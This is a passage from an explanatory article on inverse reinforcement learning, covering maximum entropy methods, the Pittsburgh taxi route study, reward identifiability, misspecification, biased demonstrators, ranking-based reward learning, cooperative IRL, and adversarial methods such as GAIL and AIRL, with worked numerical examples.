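or expert counts minus expected counts. Each update raises the weight of any feature that the expert's paths contain more often than the model's. When the two agree, the gradient is zero and the learner matches the expert's totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

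For example, suppose a driver can take a highway (feature 1) or a local road (feature 0) and takes the highway on 80% of trips. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A full step to θ = 0.3 raises the predicted share to 57%, and the gradient falls to 0.23. The steps converge to θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, where the predicted share is also 80%. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

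The program works backwards from the destination, adding up the weights of all the ways to continue from each road segment, because listing every path would take too long. These sums give the probability of each turn. The program then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment.

The Boltzmann model compares actions one junction at a time, so it can give routes different probabilities from maximum entropy. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, and routes 1 and 2 separate later. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives route 3 a half and the others a quarter each, because of where the roads fork. It can also give the same three routes different probabilities on the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, though a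 driver who decides one junction at a time might behave that way.

Ziebart and colleagues' model also has a flaw when outcomes are uncertain, because it multiplies a path's e^reward by the chance of that path. For example, an expert might choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The gamble's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 = 221, against e¹ = 2.7 for the certain reward, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 99% of the time, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.1. Ziebart and colleagues knew they were assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road map.

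Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy*, averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. The gamble is then worth 0.1, and the model predicts that the expert will choose it 29% of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

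### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of their driving over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, each treated as a state, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

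A route's 22 features counted the miles on each type of road, by speed and number of lanes as well, and the turns of each kind. The reward was a cost, and the trip ended at the destination, where costs stopped. To save time, the program considered only reasonably good routes. Given a start and a destination, each method had to predict the driver's route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
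|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Margin-based method from 2006 | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than every other method (p < 0.01), but its lead over the Boltzmann model was only about one percentage point in shared distance. Learning from drivers, instead of assuming that they take the fastest route, made more difference than the choice between these two models. The learned costs included a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

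The model can also infer a trip's destination from its first half. A taxi heading west is unlikely to be going to the east of the city, because that would be an inefficient route.

These tests measure how well the model predicts routes, not whether the learned costs are the drivers' real ones. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey say that the learner earns nearly as much reward as the expert even when the data cannot identify the expert's reward function exactly.

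### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains unknown when the learner has the expert's exact action probabilities. Their expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, with a known number λ that sets how random the choices are. They prove that anyone can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed policy:

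R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′)

The policy fixes the first term, and the rest is potential shaping with −v as the potential. A 5-by-5 grid with four actions has 100 unknown rewards. The policy gives three independent probabilities per state, 75 in all, which leaves 25 numbers free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). Under this reward, a myopic learner would behave exactly like the expert. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations in a single environment whether the expert plans ahead or just likes each action for its own sake. Cao and colleagues describe the central difficulty similarly, as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states.

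Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this to other kinds of data. They let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another way to change the reward without changing the expert's behaviour. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each has the same average as 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the expert acts the same way. They call this change *redistribution*.

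| Unlimited data on | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

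In principle, then, preference comparisons reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do. Noise in the choices helps, because a person who picks the better piece of behaviour 73% of the time shows how much better it is, while a person who always picks it shows only that it is better. This works only if the noise follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. Real people neither follow that formula exactly nor always choose correctly, and an incorrect model of their behaviour can lead to the wrong reward even with unlimited data.

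If the learner only needs the best policy for the same environment, nearly any of these sources is good enough, because all the rewards that fit the data have the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues list one exception, comparisons without noise, which show the order of outcomes but not whether a gamble between them is worth taking. The choice among the remaining rewards matters if somebody wants to use the reward to explain what a person values, or to reuse it after the environment changes.

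### The same rewards in a changed environment

The earlier example can show how a wrong reward goes unnoticed if we add an exit from A to another final state, C, which has a potential of 0. The exit gives 2 under both the original reward and the shaped one. Going to B still gives 1 under the original reward, and 5.5 followed by −0.5 a step under the shaped one.

| Situation | Going, original reward | Going, shaped reward | Exit, both rewards |
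|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The road to B now leads to C | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Original roads, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In the original task, both rewards favour the exit. After the road changes, a learner with the shaped reward gets 5.5 for going but no longer gets the deductions in B that offset it, so it takes the wrong road.

The reward of 5.5 is attached to the action of going, whatever the destination. If the reward function kept the potentials separate, the reward for arriving at C would come out as 1, so the learner would still take the exit. But nobody could drive from A to C on that road in the original task, so the recordings don't limit what the reward for doing so might be. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on the next state, then wherever the transition probabilities change, the average reward in the new environment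 could be any number, even for a reward function that fits the old data perfectly. This worst case includes moves from a simulator to the real world, where the probabilities may differ slightly almost everywhere.

Changed conditions also provide evidence if an expert can demonstrate in them. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, a driver in the original task takes the exit 73% of the time with either reward. After the road changes, the original reward still predicts 73% but the shaped reward predicts 3%, so a few trips would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. A less patient driver (γ = 0.5) on the original roads would also help, since the original reward then predicts 73% and the shaped reward 5%.

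Cao and colleagues prove that observing an expert in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The expert's reward must be the same in both, and the transition probabilities or discount factors must differ enough. With n states and k actions, the two policies give n × k equations for 2n unknown values. If the actions' effects vary enough, these equations usually have a single solution, apart from the constant. If the environments barely differ, small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

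The leftover constant, like a generous trainer's praise, is harmless in a task that never ends but can keep a learner from finishing a task that has an end.

A deadline can provide similar variety within one environment. An expert's choices with one step left depend only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state, but earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observing these choices determines the reward up to a constant. One condition is that the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps. This fails on a chessboard where each move changes the colour of the square, so some changes to the rewards of black and white squares don't affect the expert's behaviour.

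### How many demonstrations it takes

All these results assume that the learner knows the policy exactly. With real recordings, the learner has to estimate it, and rare actions are the hardest to handle because the reward depends on log π(a | s). An action that the expert takes once in 100 visits to a state has λ log π = −4.6λ, and one taken once in 1,000 visits has −6.9λ. After 100 visits, the learner may have seen neither action, in which case estimating π from observed frequencies gives minus infinity for both.

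The transition probabilities may need estimating too. Komanduru and Honorio showed that, for n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. β measures how clearly the expert's actions can beat the alternatives. With its large constants, the full formula gives at least 7 trillion samples for 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound, this is a worst-case guarantee rather than a realistic estimate, and the reward found is still only one of the many that fit.

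Recent theoretical papers state more carefully which rewards their methods can recover. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) estimates the whole set of compatible rewards from a fixed collection of recordings, and leaves the choice among them for later. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from this set, then proves how accurately a limited number of observations can recover it, including limits on the worst-case error. More data bring the estimate closer to the selected reward, which need not be the expert's.

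*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many algorithms also assume that they know the expert's discount factor γ, which measures the expert's patience. Suppose a driver at A takes the exit 73% of the time, and the learner already knows that the reward is 2 for the exit and −0.5 for each step in B. If the learner assumes γ = 0.9, it infers a reward of 5.5 for going to B. If it assumes γ = 0.5, it infers a reward of 1.5 from the same behaviour.

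## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become less likely the more reward they lose. Someone who makes the same serious mistake every evening does not fit this model. A learner using it can explain the habit only by inferring that the person likes the result, and each repetition strengthens that inference.

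### Giving in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but goes into the more distant donut branch when she passes it. Her walk is hard to explain as a plan for either meal, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted a donut from the start. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donuts.

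Both walks make sense under *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. An ordinary discount factor γ never causes this reversal, because each extra day multiplies a reward's value by the same number.

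For example, suppose a donut gives +10 when eaten and −8 one step later, while the café gives +3 and then +8. The café is better in total, by 11 to 2. With k = 1, the options look like this:

| Option | From the start | From the door of the farther donut branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut branch, 3 steps away | 0.90 | |
| Farther donut branch, 4 steps away | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Café by the direct route, 6 steps away | 1.43 | 3.00 |
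| Café by the detour, 8 steps away | 1.13 | |

Alice is a *naive* planner, who assumes that her preferences will be the same when she gets to the door. Beth is a *sophisticated* planner, who predicts that she would give in. She therefore expects the direct route to lead to a donut worth 0.67, so the detour is her best choice.

Suppose a learner watches one person make three trips, two for donuts and one by the detour to the café. The learner allows only for random mistakes, with α = 1, so it assumes that a person who values one meal at 1 more than the other chooses it 73% of the time. Someone who prefers donuts would then make these three choices with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144, and someone who prefers the café with probability 0.053. Starting from even odds, the learner becomes 73% sure that the person prefers donuts. After 30 trips in the same proportions, the odds are 22,000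 to 1 in favor of donuts.

A second learner also considers a person who prefers the café but gives in to temptation when the route passes the donuts. Suppose such a person would make each of the observed choices 90% of the time, and the learner gives this explanation a prior probability of 10% and the other two 45% each. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.073 for temptation, 0.065 for a real preference for donuts and 0.024 for a café lover who makes random mistakes. The two explanations in which the person prefers the café together have 60% of the probability. After 30 trips, this learner is nearly certain that the person prefers the café but gives in to temptation, while the first learner, having seen the same behaviour, is nearly certain that the person prefers donuts.

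Evans and colleagues' full model infers tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. After three such trips, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) agreed, but with so small a sample the true split could easily be even. In another experiment, 120 people first saw trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. Other participants, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs (Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open, for instance) and plain preferences came up more often than temptation.

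Some behaviour separates temptation from preference more clearly. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) points out that people pay to remove their own options, for example by hiring a trainer to force them out of bed at 6 a.m. A rational person could get up without the trainer, so the payment suggests that the person expects to be tempted to stay in bed and would regret doing so.

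### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In these examples, somebody decided in advance which mistakes the learner would consider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could infer the demonstrator's mistakes and values together from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases. They assume that the learner knows the environment and the resulting policy, π = p(R), perfectly, but sees neither R nor p. Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

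Cao and colleagues could remove most of the ambiguity about a reward by watching an expert in a second environment. This does not work with a demonstrator who makes mistakes, because they may make mistakes in the second environment too. Without further assumptions, for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Applied to Alice, the pairs are:

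| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs Alice's policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always errs |
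| Gives in to temptation | Café better than donuts | The sensible explanation |
| The same planner, after reversing the sign of its input | Donuts better than café | She wants the opposite and gets it backwards |

The proof for the first three rows is short. The simplest pair that fits the behaviour gives a program for π, which runs the pair's planner on its reward. A few more lines of code turn π into a planner that always outputs π, or into a reward that is 1 whenever an action matches π. So if the programming language can express these steps briefly, each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a similar result for measures of complexity that also count running time.

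The last row adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is about as complex. A learner that acted on it would work against everything Alice values.

The conclusion that simplicity leads a learner astray also requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. For example, people in one experiment changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. Centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for separating values from errors.

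These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but its complexity should be compared with that of the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is itself complex. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to produce that behaviour.

The argument from the sign-flipped pair does not depend on the conjecture, but two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the sensible pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. However, the theorem does not establish which pair is shorter, and that can depend on the programming language, which would be an odd basis for deciding whether Alice likes donuts.

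### What else the learner can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people value or how they plan, which it cannot get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. The Boltzmann model is itself a strong normative assumption.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) suggests that a few labelled examples might be enough, such as a case of bias marked as a bias, or the statement that people are at least weakly rational. These could help the learner interpret psychology papers and novels, which contain a lot of information about people's wishes and mistakes. Without the labels, a learner can treat a psychology paper as just more behaviour to predict.

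In the pessimistic case, the examples do not generalize because the brain uses the same machinery for biases and preferences. Armstrong argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste for something. Correcting the learner's errors one at a time would then help only in similar cases, and a more intelligent learner would have the same trouble, because the categories of bias and preference are unclear.

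Another kind of evidence is what people approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin points out that what people approve of often differs from what they do, and that they seem less impatient in what they say they want than in what they choose. If the underlying values are the same in both cases, the differences reveal biases. But approving is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The comparison helps only if the learner assumes that people's approval reflects their values but is distorted differently from their actions. Similarly, paying a trainer is evidence of temptation only if the person thinks more clearly when hiring the trainer than at 6 a.m.

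A learner might also look at how the demonstrator reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent. She might want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she might want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that she will lose. She takes the same action in both cases, even though the rewards are opposite. If the player were a program, its code could show which calculation it had made, as long as the variables meant what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so someone would have to work out what its parts represent.

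Known facts about human limits can narrow down the planner. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replace random noise with a limit on how long a person's planning algorithm runs, and infer this limit together with the person's goals. If a chess player looks two moves ahead and loses the queen on the third, the learner can then infer that the player was short-sighted, rather than careless or trying to lose it. This is still a normative assumption, because the learner has to assume the planning algorithm, but chess players would find it easier to accept than the assumption that such mistakes are random.

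### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

No behaviour model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a learner that assumes one model while the person follows another. The learner has unlimited data, so it finds a reward that perfectly explains the observed policy under the wrong model. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the person's true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

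| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None; even a correct model does not determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of α |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

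A wrong α is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model also works when the person's choices don't follow an exponential curve, as long as the best action in each state is the most frequent one. But a strong temptation breaks this condition. At the door of the donut shop, Alice usually chooses the donut even though the café is the better choice.

None of the three models guarantees the right best policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors in these can have large effects. Skalse and Abate had earlier left the question open, expecting the effects to be small. The paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same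 way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. In any environment where actions matter, an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a difference of 0.5 or more.

An example shows where such large differences come from. A driver can take an exit worth 2 or a road that gives an immediate reward of 451 and then a penalty of 50 on every later step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to 450, so the road is worth 1 and the driver prefers the exit. Suppose the learner knows the value of the exit and the size of the penalties but assumes γ = 0.91. The discounted penalties now add up to about 506. To explain the same choices, the learner has to infer an immediate reward of about 507, which is 56 too high. If this inferred reward is then used for planning with the correct γ of 0.9, the road seems to be worth about 57, and the planner wrongly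 chooses it over the exit.

The error is this large because two big numbers nearly cancel. With a cost of 0.5 per step instead of 50, the inferred payment would be off by only 0.56. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every reward function, so it includes such near-cancellations at any scale. Some real decisions involve a similar near-cancellation, such as weighing years of study against decades of higher pay, but many do not. If the person cares about a single event, such as one particular arrival, a wrong discount factor cannot change which policy is best.

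Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a person values left at 0.01 more than right. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, this person goes left 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference goes left 49.75% of the time. Their policies differ by only half a percentage point, but their rewards are a distance of 1 apart, the maximum. A learner would need around 160,000 observations to tell the first person from someone who is indifferent. Yet each wrong choice reduces the person's reward by only 0.01. The distance ignores scale, so a reversed preference between near-equals counts as much as one between life and death.

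The results also assume that the task has finitely many states and actions, that the person can reach every state, and that each reward function leads to exactly one policy. A model fails Skalse and Abate's test if it goes wrong for even one reward function, even if it works for almost all the others. They suggest that restricting the learner to likely rewards, such as simple ones, might rule out the worst cases, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

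The theorems therefore show that no standard model comes with a guarantee, but they don't establish how large the errors usually are. Experiments by Chan and others from 2021, cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), are more encouraging. Wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Skalse and Abate are also mainly concerned with finding out what people want, which requires a more accurate reward than imitation does.

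### Learning the mistakes from data

A learner could try to learn the planner instead of choosing a list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The demonstrators were programs with known biases, such as short-sightedness, that moved around small grids.

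The researchers tried two ways around the problem Armstrong and Mindermann had identified. One was to give the learner some tasks with known rewards. It could learn the planner from these, then hold the planner fixed and infer the rewards in new tasks. The other was to start with a planner trained to behave almost rationally, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Both rely on a normative assumption, either that the known rewards are right or that people are close to rational.

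Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases. Because the demonstrators were programs, the study does not show whether the method would work with human biases, which are probably less regular.

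### Ranking poor attempts

A learner doesn't need to model the demonstrator's mistakes if somebody says which demonstrations were better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from several poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each screen a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. The training uses the same formula as Zhu and colleagues' comparisons of driving segments, with total reward in place of total cost. An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximizes the predicted reward.

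Suppose a player's three attempts at a game clear 10, 20 and 30 bricks. A learner that matches the player's average, as Abbeel and Ng's does, aims for 20. Ranking the attempts from worst to best suggests that more bricks are better, so a learner that maximizes the reward inferred from that ranking tries to clear them all, although no demonstration shows how.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations for each, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a ball, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, the best demonstration scored over 13,000 and T-REX scored zero. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked by the game's own score. The experiments therefore show how well a learner can do with reliable rankings, but they don't test whether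 people can provide such rankings.

Extrapolation can also extend a trend beyond the point where it holds. If a learner driver makes three attempts, at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, and the instructor prefers the faster ones, the ranking fits "faster is better" at any speed. Only a ranked attempt at something like 150 km/h would show that this is false. The Atari scores mostly don't reveal this problem, because the trend happens to be right in games where more points are always better.

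More recent work asks people to rate attempts one at a time. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a person who compares two bad attempts can say that they are equally good but not that both are bad. Their method, R4, uses ratings such as bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2). It draws one attempt from each class, ranks the three by their predicted returns, and compares these ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is

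((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 = 0.67

Training adjusts the reward to reduce this error, using a smoothed version of the ranks because true ranks change in jumps. An earlier rating method pushed every attempt in a class towards the same return, whereas R4 only requires good attempts to have higher returns than neutral ones. In the version that collects ratings during training, the rating scale can also change. It can start with fine distinctions among poor attempts, then merge them into one class as the learner improves.

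Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the model can represent the person's reward, the rewards with the lowest error are exactly those that agree with the ratings. Many rewards can agree with the ratings, so this guarantee does not identify the right one. In simulated robot tasks, their method, R4, matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings and comparisons. It also beat the earlier rating method in a study of two tasks with human raters, even though the raters differed substantially. That study is better evidence for practical use than a theorem that assumes perfect ratings.

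Rankings and ratings help with temptation only if the person giving them is not tempted at the time. Alice may rank her café trips above her donut trips when she looks back on them the next day. If she ranks them while standing at the door of the donut shop, she makes the same mistake in her rankings as in her demonstrations.

### When the demonstration is a lesson

A demonstrator may also deliberately depart from the best behaviour to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The person does best by considering what the robot will learn from each action.

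In their example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that the robot does not know. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are very slightly better. The robot takes two staples to mean that it should make only staples, and one of each to mean that it should make both:

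| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would be the best performance, but the person teaches the robot best by making one of each, which lowers the reward from the person's own work by 0.02 and raises the reward from the robot's work by 4.10. Making two staples is better only if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, which means θ is below about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make two paperclips only if θ is above about 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5.

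In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with ones chosen to teach a robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The expert went to the place with the highest reward, so the robot learned where that was but little else. The instructive demonstration also visited other rewarding places, and the robot performed better after it. The demonstrator was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, which a human teacher would have to guess.

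If the robot mistakes a performance for a lesson, it infers too much from it. In the office example, a person with θ = 0.49 who simply makes the more valuable items produces two staples. A robot expecting a lesson concludes that θ is below 0.446 and makes 90 staples, losing the 4.10. The same mistake can matter more in navigation. Suppose one place gives a reward of 10 per step and another gives 8, and an expert spends the whole demonstration at the first. A robot expecting a lesson may infer that the second place is worthless, because a teacher would have shown it otherwise. If the first place later closes, the robot has no reason to go to the second.

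The opposite mistake is to treat behavior meant to teach as if it were the best way to do the task. A teacher who splits the time equally between the two places, so that the robot sees both, earns an average reward of 9 per step. A robot that matches the teacher's averages also splits its time and earns 9, though it could earn 10 by staying at the first place.

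## Does inferring a reward work on large problems, and does it beat copying?

Many of the experiments on inferred rewards so far used small grids, where a computer can quickly find the best policy for any reward. The early methods need this speed because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time the estimated reward changes. Abbeel and Ng's program solved 30 such problems to imitate one driving style. For a walking robot or a language model, solving even one takes a lot of computation.

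### A search inside a search

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe most inverse methods as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

min over π of the max over f of [J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)]

J(π, f) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function f, and π_E is the expert's policy. One player looks for an f that makes J(π_E, f) much larger than J(π, f), and the other looks for a π that closes this gap. The second search takes more computation.

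A maze with 20 junctions in a row and two exits at each has 2²⁰ routes, about a million. If only one route ends in a reward, a learner without hints may have to try most of them, and when the reward changes, the search may start again. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of trial steps grows exponentially with the length of the task. They object that imitating an expert ought to be easier than learning a task from nothing.

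### Improving the policy and the reward together

One way to save work is to improve the policy a little after each change to the reward, instead of solving the whole problem. Finn, Levine and Abbeel did this in 2016 with *guided cost learning*, which extends maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to tasks with too many paths to add up. The difficult term there is Z, the sum of e^reward over all possible paths. Guided cost learning estimates it from M paths that the current policy produces, and adjusts the reward R to maximize

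(average R(ζ) over the demonstrations) − log[(1/M) Σ e^R(ζⱼ) / q(ζⱼ)]

Here q(ζ) is the probability that the current policy produces path ζ. Dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others.

Suppose there are only two paths, with e^R equal to 3 and 1, so their sum Z is 4. Dividing a sampled path's e^R by the probability of taking that path gives an estimate of Z. If a policy takes the paths 75% and 25% of the time, the estimate is 3/0.75 = 4 or 1/0.25 = 4, so a single sample is enough. If it takes them 10% and 90% of the time, the estimate is 30 or 1.11. The average is still 4, but a small sample could be far off. The best policy for estimating Z therefore takes each path in proportion to its e^R, and the program moves its policy toward this one as it learns.

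*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in the same year, replaces the reward with a *discriminator*. This is a model D(s, a) that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The two are trained against each other:

min over π of the max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, weighted by λ to keep the policy from becoming too predictable too soon. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher when the discriminator classifies the policy's behavior as the expert's.

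If a state-action pair makes up 6% of the expert's steps and 2% of the learner's, the best discriminator estimates the probability that it came from the expert as 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, and the learner's reward is 1.39. As the learner takes that action in that state more often, the estimate falls towards 0.5. Abbeel and Ng's method compares averages of features that a designer listed, whereas GAIL's discriminator can learn differences without such a list.

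When the learner finally matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69. GAIL then has a good policy but no reward that could guide another learner. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, keeps one by building the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = e^f(s, a, s′) / (e^f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Suppose a driver moves right 73% of the time and otherwise stays in the lane. If a learner matches this driver, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for both actions, but this requires different values of f, log 0.73 = −0.31 for moving right and log 0.27 = −1.31 for staying. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the difference of 1 is how much better moving right is than staying.

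This f still mixes the reward with potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the best policy. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the shaping, leaving g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant under conditions that include predictable transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state. Outside those conditions, g can still contain some shaping.

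### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues shorten the search itself by starting the learner from states the expert visited. In the maze, a learner that starts at the last junction on the expert's route has only two exits to try. It can then start one junction earlier, already knowing what to do after that, and work back to the entrance in about 40 trials instead of a million. In general, the number of trial steps grows as a power of the task's length instead of exponentially.

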